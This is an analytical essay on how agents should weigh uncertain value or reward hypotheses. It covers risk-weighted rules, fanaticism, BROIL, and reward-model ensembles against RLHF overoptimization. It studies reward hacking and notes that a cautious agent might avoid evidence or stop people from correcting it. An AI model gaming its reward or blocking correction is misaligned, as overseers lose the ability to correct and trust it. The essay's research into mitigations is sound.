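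Value hypotheses and people are easy to confuse when the hypotheses come from people's opinions. Szabo and colleagues define the credence in a moral theory as the extent to which a society advocates it. If only one person in a hundred accepts the deontological theory, that may be weak evidence that the theory is true, which is a reason to give it a low credence. But those people would also have to live with the robot's decisions, and any claim they have to fair treatment doesn't depend on whether their theory is correct.

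## Whether a bad hypothesis should count for more than its credence

Suppose an agent has credences in value hypotheses whose scores share a unit and a zero. It could maximize expected value. If it squares its credences instead, C's credence of 0.1 becomes a weight of 0.19 when C gives an option the lowest score, and only 0.01 when C gives it the highest. The agent doesn't believe C is more likely in one case than in the other, so the difference in weight needs a justification. Three arguments might justify it, though they don't all support the same formula.

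### A permissible attitude to risk

Buchak thinks rational people can differ in how cautious they are. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an excerpt from her book *Risk and Rationality*, she gives the example of two people who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat them alike, as if extra money mattered less and less to Bob too. The theory also has strange implications for larger bets. Rabin showed that, under the theory, someone who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount.

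The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case of people reasoning as Bob does. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version with 100 lottery tickets, of which you hold one:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Average payoff | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
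| L2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 1,090 | 990.1 |
| L3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 110 | 12.1 |
| L4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 200 | 20 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Squaring the probabilities produces both preferences, but no assignment of utilities to the prizes can, because L1 differs from L2 in exactly the way that L3 differs from L4.

This is good evidence that sensible people care about guarantees, but it shows at most that caring about them is permissible, not that it is required. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes her main aim as rebutting the presumption that only expected utility maximizers are rational. If mild and severe caution are both rational, a designer can't use her argument to decide whether C's 0.1 should become 0.11 or 0.19.

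Buchak's agents also know what they want and are unsure what their actions will bring about, while an agent with value hypotheses is unsure what to want. The second agent can get around this difference by taking "whatever is really valuable" as its goal and treating the hypotheses as states of the world. But Bob applies his own caution to results he lives with himself. An agent that acts for other people has to take its attitude to risk from someone, and the theory of rational choice has no rule for choosing that person.

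### Credences with little behind them

Another argument for counting C for more than its credence is that the agent's credence of 0.1 may be little better than a guess. The assumptions are that the evidence leaves a range of reasonable credences, that picking one number would be arbitrary, and that the agent should guard against the unfavorable end of the range. Schmeidler developed capacities for cases like this, and Ellsberg's urns led Gilboa to give up the sure-thing principle.

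Preferring known chances is common. Stefánsson cites experiments that found this preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. It is less clear whether the preference is rational. Stefánsson allows that an attitude can be reasonable without being rational in the decision theorist's strict sense, and Jabarian notes in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2019) that the debate has reached no consensus.

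Jabarian adds a case in which the preference seems to be a mistake. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. You draw two balls, returning the first to its urn before drawing the second, and win if their colors match. Your chance of winning is 1/2 if you draw twice from the known urn. If you draw twice from the unknown urn, it is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of black balls. This is never below 1/2, and with 70 black balls it is 0.58. Someone who prefers the known urn at each draw therefore gives up a plan that is at least as good whatever the proportions are. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to both draws together does not make this mistake, since the two plans have the same worst case.

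Even if guarding against poor evidence is rational, it doesn't justify squaring. Suppose a designer chose the true objective by rolling a ten-sided die, with one side assigned to C. A credence of 0.1 in C would then be fully justified, but squaring would still raise C's weight to 0.19. If the evidence were instead so poor that C's probability could be as high as 0.3, squaring would still give C a weight of only 0.19. The argument supports using a set of credences that shrinks as evidence comes in, whereas a fixed distortion function makes the same adjustment however good the evidence is.

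### Options that look too good

The remaining argument concerns agents that search through many options. Suppose each value hypothesis only approximates the true objective, so its scores contain errors. The more options the agent searches, the more likely it is to find one whose score is much too high, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

For example, suppose true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 options will typically score about 4.6 above the average option, but its true value will be about 2.3 above.

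Rank weights can help when hypotheses have different errors. Let A, B and C be equally credible, and let a familiar option score 6 under each. A long search finds a new option that scores 20 under A and 2 under B and C. Its expected value is 8, so an agent that maximizes expected value chooses it. If the rank weights square the 1/3 credence in the 18-point gain, the new option is worth 2 + 18/9 = 4, and the agent keeps the familiar one. If most of the 20 is error, the rank weights have protected the agent by giving more weight to the low scores under B and C.

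But this is a rough remedy, because squaring discounts a high score whether or not it contains an error. Rank weights are more useful when nobody knows how large the errors are, since a designer who does know can correct the scores directly. In the bell-curve example, halving each option's distance from the average removes the bias, and the agent can then maximize expected value.

The argument also assumes that no hypothesis on the list is exactly right. If A were exactly right, the new option would be worth 20. But if the true objective is missing from the list, the listed hypotheses may also share an error.

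Suppose A, B and C all come from recordings of workers in a warehouse. Nobody in the recordings blocked the fire exit, so none of the hypotheses penalizes blocking it. Stacking boxes against the exit saves time and scores 9 under all three, compared with 6 for the usual arrangement. Every weighted average of three nines is 9, so blocking the exit ranks first under expected value, squared credences and maximin. Whenever one option scores higher than another under every hypothesis on the list, it also ranks higher under any weighting of them. If the true objective gives the blocked exit −50, reweighting A, B and C will not reveal that.

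The designer could assign a credence of 0.05 to the hypothesis that the true objective is missing from the list, and give low scores under it to anything that never happens in the recordings. Suppose the usual arrangement still scores 6 under this hypothesis. Maximizing expected value then rules out blocking the exit if that option scores more than 57 points lower, and weighting by squared credences rules it out if the difference is more than about 28. Caution is useful again, but only because someone suspected that the list was incomplete and guessed which options to penalize.

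### The sure-thing principle and learning

The main objection to distorting credences concerns what happens when the agent learns something. Suppose again that A, B and C are equally credible, and that the agent must choose between f and g:

| Option | A | B | C | Expected value | Value with squared credences | Expected value without C | Squared value without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
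| f | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 5 | 2.5 |
| g | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.33 | 3.78 | 3 | 3 |

With squared credences, the agent prefers f. If it rules out C, its credences in A and B rise to 1/2 each, and it prefers g. If it learns that C is true, f and g are equally good. So the agent chooses f now, although it knows it will consider g at least as good whatever it learns about C. This violates the sure-thing principle. An expected value maximizer prefers f before and after ruling out C.

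Someone like Bob could defend the reversal. When the agent rules out C, the chance that f is worth nothing rises from one in three to one in two. A guarantee of 3 might be worth having against the larger risk but not the smaller one. This defense is coherent but weaker than the one from fairness. A person with a score of 10 still exists when we compare the other two people, but a score of 10 under a false hypothesis doesn't describe anything that happens.

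The reversal also makes some evidence unwelcome. Suppose the agent can ask one question before it chooses, at no cost, and that it knows how it will choose after each answer:

| Question | Results under A, B and C | Value with squared credences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10, 10 | 4.44 |
| Is A true? | 3, 10, 10 | 6.11 |
| Is B true? | 3, 10, 10 | 6.11 |
| Is C true? | 3, 3, 10 | 3.78 |

The agent would pay for an answer to either of the first two questions, or for the whole truth, which would let it choose the better option in every case. But the answer about C reveals only part of the truth and would leave the agent with the results of g, so it would pay up to 0.67 to avoid hearing it.

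An agent that maximizes expected value never has this problem. An option's expected value now is the average of its expected values after each possible answer. An agent that waits can choose the best option after each answer, and the average of those best values can't be lower than the expected value of any single option chosen in advance. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) traces this proof to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, though most philosophers credit I. J. Good, who published it in 1967.

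Rank-dependent values lack this averaging property. Campbell-Moore and Salow report Wakker's 1988 result that any theory allowing violations of the sure-thing principle sometimes recommends avoiding free evidence, if agents foresee their own later choices. So the problem isn't limited to squaring, and milder caution reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. If the agent averages each credence with its square, it still prefers f to g after ruling out C. But if we raise the two threes in g to 4, the agent again switches from f to g, and it would give up as much as 0.22 to avoid the evidence.

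Buchak accepts this consequence for practical decisions. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she attributes it to the risk that evidence will be misleading and lead the agent to a worse choice. If B is true, learning that C is false leads the agent to switch from f, which yields 10, to g, which yields 3. For an expected utility maximizer, the chance that evidence will help always makes up for this risk, but for a cautious agent it may not.

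She suggested that an agent in this position might still have a duty to look at the evidence for the sake of accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this suggestion also fails. If the agent is cautious about the accuracy of its beliefs in the way it is about everything else, avoiding evidence can be the better way to pursue accuracy. They leave open whether such caution is irrational or avoiding evidence can be acceptable. The second conclusion is hard to accept for an agent whose main task is to find out what people value.

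Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that rationality can also require expected utility maximizers to refuse free evidence when they are unsure that they will update their credences correctly. That reason is understandable, but the agent choosing between f and g expects to reason perfectly and still refuses the evidence.

Pettigrew raises a different objection, that rank-dependent values are poor estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Expected utility values each bet at 50, and a rank-dependent rule that squares the probability of winning values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utilities and 6,250 for the rank-dependent values. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that an agent needs a ranking of its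 options, and that an option's value is not meant to predict how it will turn out. This seems right, but it means nobody should read a cautious agent's values as forecasts.

### What the agent can do about it

How much the agent loses from the reversal depends on how it plans. A *naive* agent chooses whatever looks best at each moment and ignores what it will do later. Suppose it starts with g. It will pay 0.5 to exchange g for f, because it values f at 3.94 after the payment and g at 3.78. If it then learns that C is false, it will pay another 0.4 to change back, because it now values g at 2.1 after both payments and f at 2.0 after the first. It ends up with g minus 0.9. If C is true, it ends up with f minus 0.5, which is worth 9.5, while g would have given it 10. Either way, it would have done better to keep g. Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational.

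An agent that practices *resolute choice* makes a plan and sticks to it. It can plan to choose f whatever it learns about C, and then the evidence does no harm. This may be easier for a machine than for a person, since a designer can fix the machine's policy before the machine is used. But after the agent rules out C, it has to act on a plan that it values at 2.5 when something worth 3 is available. A binding plan also covers only the evidence that someone foresaw. If a user corrects the agent in an unexpected way, the agent has to either ignore the correction or make a new plan, and replanning can bring the reversal back.

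*Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's later choices and planning around them, as the agent does when it accepts a loss to avoid hearing about C. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that such an agent also chooses a dominated plan. Suppose someone offers the agent a bonus of 0.5 to hear the answer. It predicts that it would then choose g, which is worth 4.28 with the bonus, so it refuses and takes f, worth 4.44. But it could have taken the bonus, heard the answer and still chosen f, which would have been better by 0.5 under every hypothesis.

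Buchak replies that this better plan was never available. Someone who favors sophisticated choice treats her later self much like another person, whose decisions she can predict but not make. Two people can each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and still get a result they both dislike, without either being irrational. Someone who thinks of an agent as one thing that lasts through time should instead prefer resolute choice. Buchak doesn't decide between these views, but she thinks critics can't use sophisticated choice against her while also counting the better plan as available.

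This may answer the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a designer much. A sophisticated agent that controls what it observes has a reason to stop people from telling it about C, and a designer would probably consider this a fault even if the agent's reasoning were correct.

The agent could also restrict how it updates, for example by keeping C's scores in the calculation after ruling C out. It would still compare (0, 10, 10) with (3, 3, 10) and choose f. The drawback is that the agent's choice can then depend on a hypothesis it knows to be false.

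The agent can also calculate in stages, first valuing each option after each possible answer, then applying the squared credences to those values. If it expects to learn whether C is true, f is worth 2.5 when C is false and 10 when C is true, so its overall value is 2.5 + 7.5/9 = 3.33. The value of g is still 3.78, so the agent prefers g from the start and never changes its mind. But if it expects to learn whether A is true instead, f is worth 4.44 and g 3.78. The better option therefore depends on which question comes next, even if the agent has to choose before it hears the answer.

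Of these replies, a binding plan seems to have the smallest drawbacks when a designer can list in advance what the agent might learn. That assumption is reasonable for a short task with a few possible questions, but not for an agent that will learn about people's values for years.

### Small credences and enormous scores

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, *moral uncertainty*, in which the hypotheses are rival moral theories. Each theory gives an option a *choiceworthiness*, a number for how good the option is, all things considered. The leading proposal, which William MacAskill developed, is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*, the sum of these numbers weighted by the credence in each theory. This is expected value with moral theories as the value hypotheses. The usual objection is fanaticism, which made the robot in the earlier example obey a theory with a credence of 0.01.

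Szabo and colleagues, who model moral theories as individuals with their own welfare functions, define fanaticism precisely. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any set of theories and options, adding some new theories with a total credence of at most k could determine the whole ranking, overriding the other theories. It is *Pascalian* if this holds however small k is, as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. A rule is not fanatical just because it lets one theory break a tie. If two theories with equal credences cancel each other out, a third with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably determine the ranking.

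Expected choiceworthiness and maximin are both provably Pascalian. Weighting hypotheses by squared credence is Pascalian too, because a hypothesis with any positive weight can outweigh all the others if its scores are large enough.

To see how much difference rank weights make, suppose the agent can act or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0 under every theory. The agent has a credence of 0.001 in a theory D and 0.999 in theories that agree with one another about acting. In the middle column of the table, acting scores 10 under the other theories and has a large negative score under D. In the last column, it scores −10 under the others and has a large positive score under D:

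| Rule | Largest loss under D that the agent accepts | Gain under D needed to make it act |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Squared credences | about 4,990 | about 10 million |
| CVaR, worst 0.4 | 3,990 | No gain is enough |
| Neo-additive, γ = 0.5 | about 10 | 19,990 |
| Drop 0.01 of the credence at each end | No limit | No gain is enough |

If D's score for acting is −1,000,000, that score determines the choice under the first four rules. Squaring makes the agent about twice as sensitive to it as expected value does, and the neo-additive rule makes the agent about a thousand times as sensitive. Cautious rules never make the agent less sensitive to the lowest score than expected value does, because they give that score at least as much weight as its credence. They do make the agent less sensitive to enormous positive scores, so they can reduce fanaticism about tiny chances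 of enormous gains, but they increase fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous losses.

Rank weights prevent both kinds of fanaticism only if they are zero at both ends of the list, as in the trimmed mean of Szabo and colleagues. Szabo and colleagues prove that trimming a share k from each end prevents theories with a total credence of k or less from dominating the result, but not theories with more than that. The weighted median is not fanatical at any level.

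However, their trimmed mean drops whole theories rather than an exact share of the credence, so raising one of an option's scores can lower its value. Suppose the credences are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, and the rule trims up to 0.1 from each end. If an option's scores are 0, 10 and 9.9, no theory is trimmed and the option is worth 5.39. If we raise the 9.9 to 10.1, that theory's score becomes the highest, and its credence is small enough to trim, so the option's value falls to 5. A distortion function that is flat at both ends and straight in between avoids this because it removes exactly 0.1 of the credence from each end. With that function, the same change raises the option's value from 5.49 to 5.50.

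Trimming also discards real warnings. An agent that drops 0.01 at each end will accept any catastrophe that only D predicts. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that making a rule less fanatical also makes it less sensitive to the stakes, and they suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. They object to fanaticism mainly because it is undemocratic, since a theory that few people accept can override one that most people accept. This objection matters if the theories stand for people. An agent that is only trying to find out which theory is true has no duty to favor the more popular ones. Its best reason for trimming is that a score of −1,000,000 is more likely to be wrong than right.

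That reason conflicts with the case for caution, because someone who squares credences treats a very low score under an unlikely hypothesis as a warning, while someone who trims treats it as an error. One distortion function can do both at different levels of credence. It could square credences up to 0.98 and ignore the worst 0.01, with a straight line joining the two parts. A catastrophic hypothesis with a credence of 0.009 would then get no weight, and one with a credence of 0.02 would get almost 0.04. The agent's decision could therefore depend on a difference of about 0.01 in its credence, and nobody is likely to be that precise about a moral theory.

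## Methods that weight the worst reward hypotheses more, and their results

Brown and colleagues turned moderate caution about reward functions into a working algorithm, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). It maximizes a mix of expected value and CVaR, the average score over the worst stated share of the probability:

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return).

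Both terms cover every reward function the agent thinks might be correct, weighted by its credence. Setting λ to 1 gives expected value, and setting it to 0 gives pure CVaR. The other parameter is the tail share, which the paper writes as 1 − α, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5 percent. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a tail share of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the running example comes out as follows:

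| Option | Expected value | Average of the worst tenth | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Y | 4.6 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Z | 6.0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Z wins when λ is between about 0.42 and 0.56. Below that range Y wins, and above it X wins.

This is rank-dependent utility. The distortion function has a slope of 0.5 up to 0.9 and 5.5 from there to 1, so a hypothesis's weight is between 0.5 and 5.5 times its credence, depending on where its score ranks. The values match those of the neo-additive rule with γ = 0.5, but only because C's credence happens to equal the tail share. If that credence fell to one in a million, BROIL would give C at most 5.5 millionths of the weight, while the neo-additive rule would still give it about half. BROIL can therefore choose the compromise option without letting an extremely unlikely hypothesis decide the choice, unless the scores under that hypothesis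 are enormous.

### From demonstrations to a policy

The agent uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to get its credences from demonstrations. Each possible reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the color of a square. The method assumes the demonstrator usually acts well but sometimes makes mistakes. An action's probability is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures the demonstrator's reliability. With β = 10, an action whose Q is higher by 0.1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

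A sampler then makes small random changes to the feature weights, solves for the best behavior under the new weights, and tends to keep changes that explain the demonstrations better. Over many steps, it visits reward functions in proportion to their credences. Each of 2,000 samples can count equally because more credible reward functions appear more often.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best under it, so Brown and colleagues scale every list of feature weights to length 1. This scaling affects which reward functions fall in the worst 5 percent, so what the agent guards against depends on the scaling as well as the demonstrations.

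CVaR looks awkward to maximize because the reward functions in the tail change with the policy. For a tail share t, a standard formula avoids sorting them:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of σ − (average of max(0, σ − return)) / t.

For X with t = 0.2, the expression is 0 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 8 (8 − 0.8/0.2), and 2 at σ = 10 (10 − 1.6/0.2). The maximum is 4, which is X's CVaR.

This makes the problem a linear program. Its variables are the discounted frequency of every state-action pair, σ, and one shortfall per sampled reward function. Each shortfall must be at least zero and at least σ minus the return under that reward function. Further constraints require the frequency of acting in each state to equal the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved a grid with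 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the sampling.

The same technique would help with Gini welfare, which is a weighted sum of the averages of the worst k returns. With a separate σ for each k, the program for n people would use about n² shortfalls instead of a constraint for every assignment of the weights.

The best policy may randomize, but the objective can overstate the benefit of doing so. In the earlier coin-toss example, with equal credences in the two hypotheses, λ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, BROIL's objective is 0.25 for going left and 0.5 for tossing a coin, even though a single toss provides no real hedge.

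### Measuring returns against a demonstrator

Another version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return from the agent's under each reward function before calculating the mix. Like measuring shortfalls from the best option, this removes the effect of each reward function's zero point but not the effect of its units.

The choice of demonstrator can change which option wins. If the demonstrator chose X, then Z gains 3 under C and 1 under B but loses 5 under A. Its expected loss is 2.4 and its loss in the worst tenth is 5, which gives it a value of −3.7. Y has a value of −4.4 and X has a value of 0, so the agent also chooses X. If the demonstrator chose Y, the values are 0.2 for Z, 0 for Y and −0.1 for X, so the agent chooses Z instead of copying the demonstrator. This version treats unfamiliar behavior as risky, which is sensible when the demonstrator is competent.

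### The first experiments

Brown and colleagues tested the ordinary version on a factory whose machines age through four stages. At each stage, the agent either replaces parts at a fairly predictable cost or does nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. With λ = 1, the agent never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and a tail share of 1 percent, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always replaces them in the fourth. The paper gives the returns only in graphs, which show a large gain in CVaR for a small loss of expected return. A tail of 1 percent contains only 20 of the 2,000 sampled reward functions, so a few extreme samples could have a large effect.

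The other test was a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The single demonstration avoided red on its way to the exit but didn't cover the upper right, where the shortest route crosses red squares. An agent that maximized expected return took that route. The version that compares the agent with the demonstrator avoided red when λ was small. The ordinary version with λ = 0 crossed one red square, because white squares might be costly too and a long detour would cross many of them.

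The researchers compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and LPAL, which plans for the worst possible reward function. Both of these methods try to match how often the demonstrator met each color, and both produced erratic policies that sometimes failed to head for the exit. BROIL did better on expected return and on CVaR. But the researchers measured both over the same sampled reward functions they had used to optimize BROIL's policy, so no other policy could score higher on the mix of the two that BROIL maximizes. LPAL also considers reward functions that contradict the demonstration, so its poor results aren't evidence against planning for the worst of the credible ones.

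### The policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which resembles the rank-weighted updates for several users but includes credences. The agent estimates its return under every reward function and finds σ. It then multiplies each reward function's advantage by

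credence × λ, or credence × (λ + (1 − λ)/t) if the return is no higher than σ.

For X with λ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the weights should be 0.30 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.55 on C.

The formula gives the wrong weight when a single hypothesis has more credence than the tail fraction t. With t = 0.05, CVaR is the score under C, so C's extra weight before multiplying by 1 − λ should be 1, but the formula gives 0.1/0.05 = 2. In one experiment with seven equally credible hypotheses and a 5 percent tail, the extra weight would be about 2.9 instead of 1. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the agent would be considerably more cautious than the chosen λ should make it.

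In simulations where the researchers supplied the credences, lower values of λ produced more cautious behavior. One robot could take a shortcut through an area worth +5 per step on average, with a 5 percent chance of −500. It took the shortcut when λ was high and almost entirely avoided the area when λ was low. At λ = 0, however, it did worse than at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the jump in a hypothesis's weight when it enters the tail makes training unstable.

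They then gave the agent a few comparisons between demonstrations and let it infer the reward. In one task, a robot should collect trash and stay out of a gray border. In another, a robot arm should reach a target, but an area that none of the demonstrations entered may be in its way:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray border | Steps in unknown area | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
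| Copying the better demonstrations | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Average reward function | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The trash result is the most striking. The better demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for picking up trash, and the robot could do well by staying there. Some of the credible reward functions penalized the white area and rewarded only collecting trash, so a cautious agent had to collect trash. Caution should help most when the hypotheses are wrong in different ways, as they were here.

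In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no competing method scored above 1.7. But the researchers report results only for the best value of λ, which was 0.3 for Boxing and 0.8 for the trash task. Setting λ to 1 is the same as using the average reward function, so choosing λ after seeing the results makes PG-BROIL unlikely to score worse than a method that uses that average. A designer who doesn't know the true objective can't choose λ this way. The arm and Boxing results also come from only three training runs each.

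Javed and colleagues also replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, a credence-weighted soft minimum that doesn't use ranks. The results were similar, except that with λ near 0 the robot crossed the edge of the risky area instead of avoiding it, and the best λ for collecting trash was 0.7 instead of 0.8. The soft minimum needed a parameter of 0.001 in one task and 1 in the other because it depends on the size of the rewards, whereas CVaR's tail share was 5 percent in both.

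### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the later work on uncertain rewards concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. After enough of this training, the responses get worse even though their scores keep rising, a problem called *overoptimization*.

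Sampling from a full probability distribution over large reward models is impractical, so researchers often train several models and treat them as equally credible. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from such an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The mean and the minimum are ordered weighted averages, but the variance penalty isn't. With A, B and C as reward models and X, Y and Z as responses, the rules give these values:

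| Rule | Rank-based? | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | 6.00 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Minimum | Yes | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | No | 4.13 | 4.31 | 5.04 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | No | −3.33 | 4.22 | 2.56 |

The larger penalty gives X a value of −3.33, although no reward model scores it below 0. A variance penalty can also lower a value when one of the scores rises. If A's score for Y rises from 5 to 10 and the others stay at 4, the value of Y falls from 4.22 to 2. Rank weights can't produce a value below the lowest score or lower a value when a score rises.

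Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment to label pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labeled pairs, each with a different random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree.

They tested *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. All three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones, so much of the benefit came from having several reward models, regardless of the rule used to combine them. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

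With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it. An agent with a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made its responses noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty, so training on the mean apparently favored responses that some members overrated.

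The minimum of five equally credible scores is their CVaR with a tail share of 0.2. With 100 members, the minimum corresponds to a tail share of only 0.01, so the rule becomes more cautious as members are added. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is typically 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. CVaR with a fixed tail share doesn't keep getting more cautious in this way. The gap between the mean and the minimum is small in an ensemble of five, which may be one reason researchers have paid little attention to other rank weights.

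Taking the minimum over several reward estimates also requires the estimates to share a zero point, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't provide. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes this minimum after shifting each estimate using its scores for other recorded responses to the same prompt, which makes the zero points comparable.

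Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalize departures from the original language model more heavily where the variance is high. Their ten reward models, trained with identical data and settings, gave quite different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. In a toy problem with three possible responses, the method cut the chance of doing worse than the original policy from 39 percent to 0.15 percent. With real language models, it made results vary less between training runs, but this is weaker evidence because a heavier penalty would reduce variation simply by keeping the model closer to where it started.

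### One formula for several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of possible rewards with a worse one, but pays a cost of β times the distance between the two. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales. The resulting value of a response is

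−β ln (average of e^(−r/β)).

This is the soft minimum again, except that a large β now brings it close to the mean, because any change the adversary makes is heavily penalized, and a small β brings it close to the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty.

For other distributions, the variance penalty is only an approximation. With β = 5 in the running example, the exact values are 4.04 for X, 4.31 for Y and 5.10 for Z, close to those with a penalty of 0.1. With β = 1 they are 1.10, 4.24 and 3.97, while a penalty of 0.5 gives −3.33, 4.22 and 2.56. The approximation fails when a few members' scores differ greatly from the rest, which is when caution matters most. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because five members provide too little information for anything more refined, and even a variance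 estimated from five has a typical error of about 71 percent.

The soft minimum formula gives the mean and the minimum as its two limits, but it doesn't cover the other ordered weighted averages because it isn't rank-based between those limits. CVaR and the soft minimum can both be described as the lowest expected value an adversary can achieve by changing the credences. CVaR sets a hard limit on how far each credence can rise, while the soft minimum allows any change but penalizes the adversary for it.

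Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, so that designers have one less number to choose, though they admit that the two play different roles. With the penalty coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, their formula would multiply the variance by 50, whereas Coste and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1 in some of their PPO runs. Poorly calibrated reward models might explain part of this 500-fold difference, but it is so large that the two numbers should probably stay separate.

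The paper also derives the opposite rule. If we treat a higher reward as a higher chance of success and ask which responses are likely to succeed, the value becomes β ln (average of e^(r/β)), which is never below the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. The mathematics therefore supports caution only if we have already decided to plan for an adversary.

The paper proposes CVaR for rewards with heavy tails but has no experiments. It cites a 2024 method by Dorka that predicts a distribution of rewards and optimizes its lower quantiles. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 test of CVaR across an ensemble of reward models, and no direct comparison of intermediate rank weights with variance penalties, though either may exist. The available comparisons are only between the minimum and the variance penalty.

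### Errors that every member shares

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared ways of combining reward models on grade-school math problems, whose answers can be checked. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single reward model gave 9. These differences are far too small to rank the rules.

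Averaging helps only with errors that differ between members. If J members have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error, as a share of one member's, is

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. In another test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

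Rank weights don't correct errors that all members share, as the example of the blocked fire exit showed. Neither do the soft minimum and the variance penalty. If every member overrates long, confident answers by 5 points, both of these rules also overrate them by 5 points, and the variance doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the answers were actually 5 points better. Low variance can therefore mean that the members are right or that they all make the same error.

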